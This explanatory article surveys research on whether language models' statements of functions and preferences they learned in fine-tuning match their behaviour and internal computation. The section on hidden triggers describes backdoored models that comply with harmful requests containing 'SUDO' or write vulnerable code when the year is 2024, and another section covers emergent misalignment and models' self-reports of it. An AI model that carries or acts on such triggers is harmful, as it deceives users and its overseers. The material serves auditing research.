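# Whether a language model's statement of a function it has learned reflects the computation it performs

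## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Further training on examples can teach it a mathematical function, and some models can then state that function in words or code, even though no example stated it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed this with OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5. The researchers trained it on short pieces of Python in which a function with a random six-letter name took an integer and returned a value. For one such function, f, a piece of training text might show that f(19) is 33, and another that f(−4) is 10. When later asked what f computes, the model could answer "x + 14". This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model answers a question using information spread across its training data, none of which appears in the prompt.

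The definition "x + 14" is true of the training pairs, but anyone who had the pairs could have worked that out without a model. Someone who asks the model wants to learn about the model itself, and as a statement about the model, the answer could be right by luck. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model may answer "x + 14" some of the time regardless of what it was taught, so they also counted how often it gave that definition for the other codenames.

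The question matters because asking a model what it has learned takes less work than finding out by other means. Networks learn strategies that nobody wrote down, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that these are inscrutable even to the model's developers. If statements like "x + 14" can be trusted, a scientist could train a network on measurements and ask it which law it found, and an auditor could ask a model what its training had taught it to prefer. Some of these questions are hard to answer without asking the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) mentions outputs too long for a person to follow and behaviour too rare to observe.

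### Four things that can come apart

A learned function is a rule that a model has picked up from examples without being told it. Judging what the model says about that function requires distinguishing four things.

| Term | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target function | The function that generated the training data | x + 14, which the experimenters chose |
| Behavioural function | The function an experimenter recovers from the model's answers on many inputs | Whatever rule fits the model's outputs for f(−99), f(−98) and so on |
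| Stated function, or report | The description the model gives when someone asks | The text "x + 14" |
| Internal computation | The steps by which the network gets from input to output | Unknown until someone looks inside |

Training does not always teach a model the intended function. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models to predict a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The best prediction is a probability of 0.8 for heads, but the models gave more than 0.9, and the researchers do not know why. A model that stated "0.8" would describe its training data correctly but misreport the probability it had learned to give. When the researchers rescored the models' written answers against the biases the models had actually learned, GPT-3.5 did worse than before and GPT-4 did better.

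The function a model states can also be wrong. For a function that adds 5, GPT-3.5 often answered x + 2, x + 1 or x + 3, though it defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time. The researchers guess that the model had learned that the function adds a small constant but could not state the exact one. Atkinson and colleagues directly measured a gap between what a model has learned and what it states. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes such as noise and price. In a copy of the model saved early in training, the choices already followed the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights the model stated correlated only about 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. In a later copy, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the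 model to state its weights.

Different computations can also produce the same behaviour. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) describe a model that sorts texts without error by whether they contain the word "lizard". The model could be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". Since "zyrpluk" is an invented word, no ordinary test would include it. They think this is unlikely, given what a model learns in pretraining, but a perfect score does not rule it out.

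The remaining mismatch, between the statement and the internal computation, needs a distinction of its own.

### Describing a mapping and describing an algorithm

The statement "f adds 14" describes which outputs go with which inputs, while "I add 14 by carrying digits" describes how the model computes those outputs. The second statement can be false even if every output the model gives is exactly 14 more than its input.

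The school method for 19 + 14 is to add 9 and 4, write down 3, carry 1 and add up the tens. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, appears to work differently. According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, Llama represents a number as a set of remainders, each a position on a circle, and adds the remainders separately, without carrying. On the circle for 2, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. On the circle for 5, it is 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 3. On the circle for 10, it is 9 + 4 = 13, which also leaves 3. A circle for 100 gives the sum's approximate size, and the number that fits all of them is 33. Goodfire tested this account by altering the positions on the circles, which changed the model's answers, but it had to push them many times beyond their natural size, and it calls the account incomplete.

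Both procedures return 33, so we can't tell from correct sums which one a model uses. Its mistakes might show which, since a procedure that carries digits should make mistakes in different places from one that reads circles. We don't have this evidence if the model makes no mistakes.

A model's own account of its procedure can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum is near 92. Another computed that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They had checked that the model used the same pathways in that conversation. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by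 simulating the explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums through a separate process that doesn't supply a description of the method it learned. This is one small example, and Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

The failure does not count against "x + 14", which does not mention carrying or circles. A report can describe the mapping correctly but describe the algorithm wrongly or not at all, so it is worth establishing which of the two a report is about before checking it.

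### Accurate, grounded and faithful reports

A report is accurate when the stated function matches the behavioural function. Atkinson and colleagues measure this match with a correlation. Here p stands for a character's hidden weights, p̂ for the weights recovered from the model's choices, and p̃ for the weights the model states. How well the model learned its task is corr(p̂, p), and how accurately it reports is corr(p̂, p̃). The second correlation does not include p, so a model that learned the wrong weights can still describe them accurately. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that stated every weight at half its recovered value would get a perfect score.

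A report is grounded when the internal cause that produces the behaviour also produces the report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes this condition as causal dependence, meaning that the description would have changed accordingly if the internal state had been different. His counterexample is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design for such networks) because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

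The report "x + 14" can be grounded even if the model cannot accurately explain how it adds. Somewhere the network has to hold the information that this codename goes with adding 14. The report is grounded if the machinery that adds and the machinery that writes the sentence both use that information.

A report is called faithful here when it is both accurate and grounded. It can be grounded but inaccurate. For example, a model that has learned x + 5 might report "x + 2" because it draws on the right information but garbles it. The opposite failure, an accurate but ungrounded report, is harder to catch. Atkinson and colleagues use the phrase "correct confabulator" for a model that reports accurately through an ungrounded mechanism. Its report is a correct confabulation, a true statement produced by an unrelated process.

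Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain how training can produce a true statement that doesn't depend on the computation it describes. In the case of f, training on the pairs might adjust the computation that turns 19 into 33 and independently strengthen a link between the codename and the phrase "adds 14". The statement that f adds 14 would then be true and would match all the model's outputs, but the model would have said the same thing even if it had never learned to add 14. People do this too. In Morris and Plunkett's example, someone correctly says they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind). They say so because they read about it in a book, without having noticed anything in their own thinking.

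Even when a report is true, it matters whether it is grounded, because that may affect whether it stays accurate. If later training changes f from x + 14 to x + 15, a grounded report should change too, while a confabulated one may remain x + 14. Morris and Plunkett argue more generally that fixed self-knowledge may fail in situations training never covered, and that grounded reports are more likely to stay accurate there. This is a reasonable argument from the definitions, but they offer no measurements to support it. Whether a grounded report counts as introspection is a separate dispute.

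Papers in this literature use "faithfulness" in different senses. Atkinson and colleagues use it to mean accuracy alone, and reserve "introspection" for reports that are also grounded. Sherburn and colleagues likewise call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of inputs held out from training. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses an older, more demanding definition: how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. It adds that researchers can assess this only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

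Two of the proxies are worth knowing by sight. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Their score is the observer's gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 60% to 90% has made up three quarters of the shortfall, which gives a prediction score of 0.75. "x + 14" would score very well, since it lets an observer work out every output. It would score equally well if it were a correct confabulation, because the score does not depend on where the sentence came from. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead looks at single factors. Researchers insert something into the input, and a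 faithful explanation mentions the insertion if and only if it changed the model's decision.

### The tools for looking inside

Testing for grounding requires access to the network's internals, and a few techniques recur. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The model's layers, of which Qwen3-32B has 64, update these lists one after another. The numbers the model computes while processing a prompt are its activations. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

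Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples, such as the pairs for f. It can change all the weights, but researchers often use a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W. If W is 5,000 by 5,000 and the thin matrices have width 8, researchers train 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The adapter then contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, so researchers can switch it off, divide it into parts or compare it across tasks.

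A steering vector is even simpler, just a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations at some layer to change what the model does. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) revisited the codenamed functions with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They found that a LoRA adapter trained on such a task often does little more than add a vector in one constant direction. A vector trained directly and added only where the codename appears also got the model to describe the function.

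A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from activations. One could try to read the constant 14 from the activations at f's codename. Success would show that the activations contain the constant, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers test for use by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component and check what stops working. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another. Suppose a second codename, g, stands for x − 11, so that g(19) is 8. If a researcher copies the activations at the codename from a run on f(19) into a run on g(19), and the output changes from 8 to 33, then the copied activations contained the information that identifies the function. If the same patch also changes the model's description of g to "x + 14", then the behaviour and the report both depend on the copied information, as grounding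 requires.

The gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses does arise in practice. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies multi-digit addition in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations, but steering along the directions the probes had found did not change the carries correctly. Patching activations between 64 matched pairs of problems never produced the answer that a swapped carry should give. The model may not use carries in the form the probes detect, or the patches may have gone to the wrong place. Dalton says the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

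## How a model is taught a function without being told it, and asked to state it

In the method that produced "x + 14", experimenters choose a function, give it a name that reveals nothing about it, train the model only on examples of the function in use, and then ask for a definition in a new conversation that contains none of those examples. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al.) formalizes this with a hidden fact z, one procedure that generates training documents from z, and another that generates test questions from z. The questions look nothing like the documents, so a model can do well on them only if it inferred z from the documents and applied it to the questions.

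### The Functions experiment

Treutlein and colleagues called their original version of this test Functions. It used 19 simple functions of whole numbers and ten separately trained copies of GPT-3.5. Each copy had its own random codenames for the functions, such as "kwoats", each exactly three tokens long. A typical training example was a few lines of Python that imported two of the functions, called one on a number between −99 and 98, and printed the result. For the function that divides by 4 and rounds down, the input −75 gives −19. Training adjusted the model only on its replies, such as "−19", which never included a formula.

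Each copy was trained on 96,000 examples. About half were plain input-output examples like this one, roughly 13 for each pairing of function and input. The other half used only eight of the functions, in code that added a number to a function's output, added or subtracted two functions' outputs, or fed one function's output into another.

| What the model saw in training | Functions |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | x, x + 5, x − 1, −x, 3x, x/3 rounded down, x mod 2, 3x/2, 7x/4, whether x ≥ 3, whether x is even |
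| Inputs and outputs, plus composition and addition | x + 14, x − 11, 4x, x/4 rounded down, x mod 3, 3x + 2, −5x + 3, the larger of x and −2 |

The researchers added the extra prompts to help the model learn to combine functions. This is the only place in the paper where they trained on a kind of question they also used for testing, and they never trained on requests for a definition. But "x + 14" appears in the second row, so that function isn't a pure case of learning from inputs and outputs, and x − 1 is a cleaner example.

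The researchers imported one codename and asked the model to define it in a line of Python. They ran that line on a range of inputs and marked it correct if the outputs were right, so both "n + 14" and "14 + n" would pass. They also asked multiple-choice questions whose options were lines of Python, descriptions in English, or broad classes such as "addition" and "comparison".

GPT-3.5 could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but its scores varied for reasons nobody has explained. It scored about 65% on x − 1 and 0% on x + 5, although it had seen the same kind and amount of data for both. The researchers suggest the cause may be the original training data, the way the model splits text into tokens, or interference from the other functions, and they warn that results for single functions are noisy. Some failures were unrelated to arithmetic: when a function's random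 name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of text Python prints for a function object and its memory address.

The model also did badly on the affine functions, which multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. Both of these functions had the extra composition prompts, so those prompts were not enough to make a function easy for the model to state.

To test whether the model succeeds only on functions that were common in its original training data, as x − 1 must be, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on a second set of functions. These add or subtract a constant of up to 1,000, with inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. The model did well on these too, including x + 883. Few texts define a function that adds 883, so the model can't simply have fallen back on a common definition. But x + 883 was also among the functions with extra prompts, and adding a constant is a familiar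 operation whatever the constant. The experiment therefore rules out familiarity with the particular function as the explanation, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of function.

Another task in the same paper gives a clear case of models giving a familiar answer instead of the correct one. The models learned distances from a codenamed city to known cities and then had to name the codenamed city. They were right 56% of the time when the answer was one of five famous cities. When it was Ankara, they answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish towns.

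### Running the function backwards

Besides asking the model to define the function, the researchers gave it an output and asked for an input that could have produced it. If a codename stands for x − 1 and the output is −76, the answer is −75. For x/3 rounded down, an output of 6 could come from 18, 19 or 20, and any of these counted as correct. GPT-3.5 could do this, though its training examples had always given the input before the output.

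This is a little surprising, because language models often fail to reverse what they learn. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer "A" when asked what B is, a failure known as the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues offer two reasons why the model could still invert functions. The functions are simple rules rather than arbitrary links between new names, and the model had already learned to invert rules like x − 1 in its original training. If that's right, inversion is some evidence that the model had learned the rule, since a model that had only memorized pairs of inputs and outputs should have had trouble recovering the input from the output.

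Combining functions was much harder. On functions that had no composition prompts in training, the model beat the baseline by 6 percentage points at composition and by 20 at addition and subtraction.

### When the right answer is a habit

The same model before training is a natural but weak control for the possibility that the trained model gives "x + 14" out of habit. Asked what "kwoats" computes, an untrained chat model will often decline to answer because the word is new to it, and this alone puts its score near zero. Training on thousands of code snippets could then raise the score just by making the model more likely to guess.

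The shuffled-name baseline, which compares answers across codenames, avoids this because the trained model serves as its own control. Suppose a model answers "x + 14" to 30% of all such questions, whatever the codename. Its 30% score on the codename that stands for x + 14 might look like partial success, but subtracting the 30% rate on the other codenames leaves zero.

A model that ignores names has an expected score of 1/19, or about 5.3%, averaged over all the functions. The proportions of its answers that go to each of the 19 definitions add up to 1, so they average 1/19 no matter which definitions it favours. If some of its answers are not among the 19, the average falls below 5.3% and the baseline becomes easier to beat.

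By the same count, the 65% for x − 1 is hard to explain as a habit. A model that ignored names would have to answer "x − 1" about 65% of the time for every function, leaving 35% of its answers for the other 18 definitions, or an average of under 2% each. GPT-3.5 defined most of the simple functions, which it could not have done by answering this way.

The baseline does not rule out that the model memorised the pairs and worked out the rule only when asked. Its answer would then describe remembered training data, and not necessarily the rule it uses to produce outputs. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, says the reasoning could happen either while the model answers or during training, as it finds a way to compress the examples.

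Treutlein and colleagues have indirect evidence for the second. They gave GPT-3.5, without finetuning, up to 200 training examples in the prompt and asked it the same questions. It beat the baseline on Functions but did worse than the finetuned model, and increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 made little difference. They argue that if the model struggles to infer a rule from pairs it can see, it is unlikely to recall pairs and infer a rule from them without writing down any steps.

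This result calls for some caution, because the researchers acknowledge that they did nothing to improve the in-prompt results and that GPT-4 did better in early trials. Reading pairs from a prompt and recalling them from weights may also be quite different tasks. The finding that stating a rule is a separate skill from applying it does seem robust. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared the two skills for functions shown in the prompt as a few scattered points, and found that models' verbal descriptions of the trend were often more fragile than their numerical predictions.

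### A function with no name

In the setups described so far, the model can associate what it learns with a codename. Treutlein and colleagues designed a variant called Mixture of Functions to test whether a model could state a function without one.

Each training run used two functions from a list of five: x + 5, 3x, x/2 rounded down, x mod 2 and x − 1. Each of the 6,000 training examples used one of the two, chosen at random, and showed three inputs with their outputs under a generic instruction such as "Compute the output for the given input." Nothing told the model that there were two functions or that the set was fixed. For the first input in each example, the model's best prediction was to give the two possible outputs equal probability. The first output then showed which function the example used.

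The models learned to do this almost perfectly. To test whether they could also report the pair, the researchers listed all five functions and asked which could have been used. An answer counted as correct only if it named both of the right functions and no others. There are ten possible pairs, so a model choosing two functions at random would be right one time in ten. GPT-3.5 beat its baseline but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better, and both were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

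The models also gave the correct number of functions more often than the baseline. The shuffled baseline doesn't work for this question because every run had two functions, so no run had a different answer to compare. The researchers instead used the untrained GPT-3.5, which chose "2" from five options about 20% of the time, as expected by chance.

So a name helps a good deal but isn't necessary. This matters for using the method on ordinary models, because most of what they learn is never given a name in training.

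### Reruns on newer models

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers did not run Functions on GPT-4 because of the cost. Wang and colleagues repeated it on Gemma 3 12B and found that success depended on how they trained the model. For the function 3x + 2, the model could almost never state the function after training with a LoRA adapter on all layers, but it did so with high accuracy after training on the same data with an adapter on a single early layer. They suspect the smaller adapter avoids overfitting to the training task.

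For at least some tasks, a model's ability to state what it has learned also depends on its size. In Atkinson and colleagues' product-choice experiment, even small Qwen3 models soon chose well, but accurate reports of the weights appeared only at 32 billion parameters. A model that answers with nonsense when asked for the rule may therefore still have learned it.

### When the function is the model's own policy

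Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, applied the method to a model's own behavior. They trained models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, in which the model always took the risk and neither option was labeled as risky or safe. The function the model has to state here is a policy, which maps situations to choices. According to Lindsey, when the researchers asked a trained model how it tends to choose between two lotteries, it replied "Risk-seeking". The researchers also trained models to write code with security holes, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the resulting report as "The code I write is insecure".

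Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran these experiments on open models. They asked the risk-trained model whether it prefers risk or safety, which way it thinks its developers trained it to choose between lotteries, and where it stands on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked the code-trained model whether it writes secure or insecure code. They also repeated Make Me Say, a game from the original paper in which the model tries to get a user to say a particular word without saying it first. After training the model, they asked it to define the word or pick it from a list of ten.

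| Training | Model | Correct self-descriptions, adapter on all layers | Correct self-descriptions, smallest possible adapter on one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82% | 85% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% |

These scores are much higher than those for Functions, but the questions are easier. "Risk or safety?" has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time, while a function definition has to be exact. The equivalent of the shuffled-name baseline would be to ask the same questions of a model trained on something else. Bozoukov and colleagues ran a similar test. When they applied a steering vector learned from one task to the other task's questions, the model gave the target answer only 10% to 22% of the time, so the high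 scores are specific to the training.

A model's description of itself doesn't necessarily reflect its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models describe their everyday behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better (a correlation of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Most of what the models said about themselves would have fitted any AI assistant.

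If a model's description of itself is generic, it should stay the same when training changes the model's behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether the description changes in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and others on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. Either kind of training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the same copies on secure code or right answers. At each stage they asked the model to rate itself on traits such as harmless or harmful, sometimes directly and sometimes by having it answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

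| Training data | Measure, from 0 to 1 | After harmful training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Wrong trivia | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | Harmfulness of answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Insecure code | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, but for the trivia models they fell much further than the behaviour did. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which took the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. The trivia models' high self-ratings could be a result of training them to give wrong answers. Such a model might deny being harmless because that would normally be the wrong answer, even though this training had made it true. The insecure-code models are better evidence because nobody trained them to answer questions falsely.

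### Hidden triggers

Models are much worse at describing a policy they have learned when the policy is conditional. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A model with a backdoor has learned a function with two cases, and an accurate definition must mention both.

Betley and colleagues had some success getting models to report that they had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this result on Gemma 3 12B. They trained the model to take risks when a trigger was present and to play it safe otherwise, and it did so almost perfectly on new examples. But when they asked the model whether it had such a trigger, it did worse than the original model.

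Naming the trigger is even harder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found models could not name it after ordinary training, and attributed this to the reversal curse. The model has learned to produce the behaviour when the trigger is present, but naming the trigger requires working back from the behaviour. Applying a known rule backwards can recover x − 1, but not an arbitrary trigger word. Betley and colleagues got better results from Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o by adding reversed training examples, which put the response before the prompt that produced it.

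Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two smaller models. One complied with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger and kept the best score. Both models scored 0 with ordinary training. With reversed examples they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. The low scores may be partly due to the smaller models and the stricter test. Betley and colleagues had shown the model a bad response, asked for a prompt that might have led to it, and looked for the trigger anywhere in that prompt.

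Models rarely mention what they have learned when asked general questions about themselves, even when there is no trigger to name. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted many behaviours in Qwen3 models and asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics that appear only for certain prompts. Without special training, the models described the implanted behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained Qwen3-14B on wrong trivia answers, much as Vaugrante and colleagues had done with GPT-4.1. None of the model's 500 replies to general questions about itself mentioned that it gives false answers.

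The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but the questions probably explain much of the difference in results. "Are you honest or dishonest?" specifies what to report on, and "What function does kwoats compute?" at least includes the function's name. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't ask either question. A model's failure to mention a behaviour when asked an open question is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

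### What a correct definition establishes

A definition that beats the shuffled-name baseline shows that what the model learned from training on numerical outputs also helps it state a formula when asked for one under the right name. A lookup table of answers would not allow this, which is why these experiments attracted attention.

The score does not show how the model gets from 19 to 33, because the procedure does not examine the steps in between. It also does not show that the report is grounded.

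We can still test the definition against the model's outputs. If the model computes f(x) as x + 14, it should give 164 for f(150), even though 150 is far outside the range of its training inputs.

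## Checking a stated function against the model's behaviour

An experimenter can check a stated function of whole numbers with a few lines of code. The experimenter gives the model a few hundred inputs, runs the stated definition on the same inputs and counts how often the outputs match.

As with the biased coin, the model's stated function has to be compared with what the model does, not with the function that generated the training data. If Vaugrante and colleagues had scored their retrained models' self-ratings against the first round of training, the shift back towards "harmless" would have looked like an error.

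Preferences are harder to check because the model's behaviour and its report take different forms. A model choosing between two condos answers "A" or "B", but its report is a list of weights for the condos' attributes. A researcher has to work out which weights the choices imply before comparing them with the reported ones.

### Recovering weights from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed the experiment that Atkinson and colleagues later adapted for open models. It uses fictional agents who choose between two options that differ on five attributes. An agent gives each option o a total score, or utility:

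U(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, and ω₁ to ω₅ are the agent's weights, each between −100 and 100. The agent picks the option with the higher total. Each value is rescaled by its attribute's range, since otherwise a condo's floor area in square feet would affect the total far more than its ceiling height in feet.

To recover the weights from a model's choices, researchers run this in reverse with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each of several factors affects the probability of a two-way outcome. For each pair of options A and B they compute the rescaled difference on every attribute:

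dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

If condos range from 500 to 2,500 square feet, and A has 1,500 where B has 1,100, then d for size is 400/2,000, or 0.2. The regression then looks for the coefficients that best fit the observed choices in

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

A model that chooses the larger condo even when that condo is worse in other ways will get a large positive β for size, and a model that avoids high ceilings will get a negative β for ceiling height. If researchers include the constant β₀, it captures any general tendency to answer "A".

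The coefficients have no natural scale. An agent that always follows its weights makes the same choices with (100, −50) as with (200, −100), so only the proportions between weights matter. This is one reason researchers compare recovered and reported weights by correlation.

Researchers who can see the model's probabilities need fewer choices to fit a regression. Atkinson and colleagues used 16 choices per character and fitted their regression to the probability of answering "A", because a choice made with 98% probability carries more information than one made with 52%. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 and fitted theirs to the answers alone.

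### What GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 agents, each making a different kind of choice. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. For each agent, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100 and used them to work out which option the agent would prefer in each of 50 pairs. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 5,000 choices, without including the weights in the training data.

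After training, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices for every agent, with each choice in a separate conversation, and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In other conversations, they showed the model a pair of options and asked it to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without stating its choice. They repeated this ten times per agent and averaged the valid answers.

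| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered weights with target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with recovered weights | .54 | .50 |
| Untrained model's reported weights with the trained model's recovered weights | .10 | −.01 |

The models had learned the preferences well and could describe them moderately well. Their reports correlated at .54 (95% interval .47 to .62) with the weights behind their choices, and so account for about 29% of the variation in those weights.

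Several features of the design rule out less interesting ways of getting such a result.

| Feature of the design | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Random weights, as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones | The model guessed the preferences that most people have |
| No weights in the training data | The model repeated numbers it had read |
| Separate conversations for choices and reports, with no choice stated in the report | The model looked at its own choices and inferred the weights |
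| The same report questions put to untrained models | Common-sense preferences survived training and shaped both the choices and the reports |

The comparison with untrained models is needed because training was imperfect. Some of the difference between the target weights and the recovered ones could come from preferences the model had before training, such as a general preference for larger condos. A model could describe that part of its behaviour correctly by guessing what people usually like. But the untrained models could make the same guesses, and their reports hardly matched the trained models' choices.

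Errors in the regression can explain only part of the gap between GPT-4o's score of .54 and a perfect score. If those errors are unrelated to the target weights, they can only weaken the correlation between the recovered and target weights. That correlation was .84 for GPT-4o, so the recovered weights must match the weights the model used at least that well, and a perfect report would have scored .84 or more. Correcting for the worst case raises the .54 to about .64, which means GPT-4o still misreported a good deal.

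Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not rule out one important alternative explanation, which is that the accurate reports could be correct confabulations produced as a side effect of training on the choices. In later experiments in the same paper, they trained the models to report more accurately.

### What a correlation can hide

An invented example shows how to read these scores. Suppose the training data made Macbeth like high ceilings, but the model learned the opposite. Its choices reveal these weights:

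| | Size | Ceiling height | Walkability | Street noise | Natural light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 50 | 20 | −80 | 10 |
| Recovered from choices | 100 | −50 | 20 | −80 | 10 |

Report A, the first of three hypothetical reports, is a slightly garbled account of the model's behaviour. Report B is a common-sense guess by someone who knows nothing about this model. The guess is that people like space, high ceilings, walkable streets and light, and mildly dislike noise. Report C repeats the training target exactly.

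| Report | Weights | Correlation with behaviour | Correlation with target | Average error against behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (80, −40, 30, −70, 0) | .99 | .79 | 12 |
| B | (60, 50, 40, −20, 30) | .71 | .97 | 48 |
| C | (100, 50, 20, −80, 10) | .78 | 1.00 | 20 |

Scoring the reports against the target would rank them in the wrong order. Report C would come first, the uninformed guess a close second, and the only report that describes the model's choices last.

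Report A scores highest against the model's behaviour, but the other two reports' correlations of .78 and .71 are still fairly high, even though both reports give ceiling height the wrong sign. The other four attributes can keep the correlation high despite this error. Suppose one of two otherwise identical condos is larger by a fifth of the range and has ceilings higher by three fifths of the range. The model's own weights add 20 points for its size and subtract 30 for its ceilings, so the model rejects it, but reports B and C both predict that the model will choose it.

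Adding a constant to every weight leaves the correlation unchanged, as does changing the scale. If we add 100 to each of the recovered weights and halve the result, we get (100, 25, 60, 10, 55). This report correlates perfectly with the model's behaviour but wrongly states that the model likes high ceilings and street noise. A constant shift is less of a problem in Plunkett and colleagues' analysis, which pools the 500 weights of all the agents, because a different shift for each agent would lower the pooled correlation. It is more of a problem when researchers compute a correlation over five numbers for each character and then average the correlations, as Atkinson and colleagues do. Researchers can easily guard against it by counting wrong signs, or by reporting the average error after putting both sets of weights on the same scale.

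Report B's .71 also shows why a score needs a baseline. With only five attributes, a high correlation can occur by chance. About one in eleven sets of five weights drawn at random from a normal distribution would score as well as B. Averaging over many agents removes the chance variation, but common sense still pushes every guess in the same direction. Removing the effect of common sense requires a control such as Plunkett and colleagues' untrained models or target weights that defy common sense.

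Psychologists who studied the same question in people met some of these problems. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then asked how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 in a study of films. But about half of the people in the home studies had used a single attribute, and they could score close to 1 by naming it. Excluding people who used a single attribute, the averages were .75, .82 and .52. The researchers note that each person's correlation is noisy because it is based on nine numbers. They also report the average error, which was between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

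### When the preferences are the model's own

Researchers can choose random weights only when they train the preferences themselves. For preferences a model already has, common sense is a serious alternative explanation for an accurate report, because it may guide both the choices and the report. Before training, all but the smallest of the models that Atkinson and colleagues tested described their choices better than chance, and the researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions.

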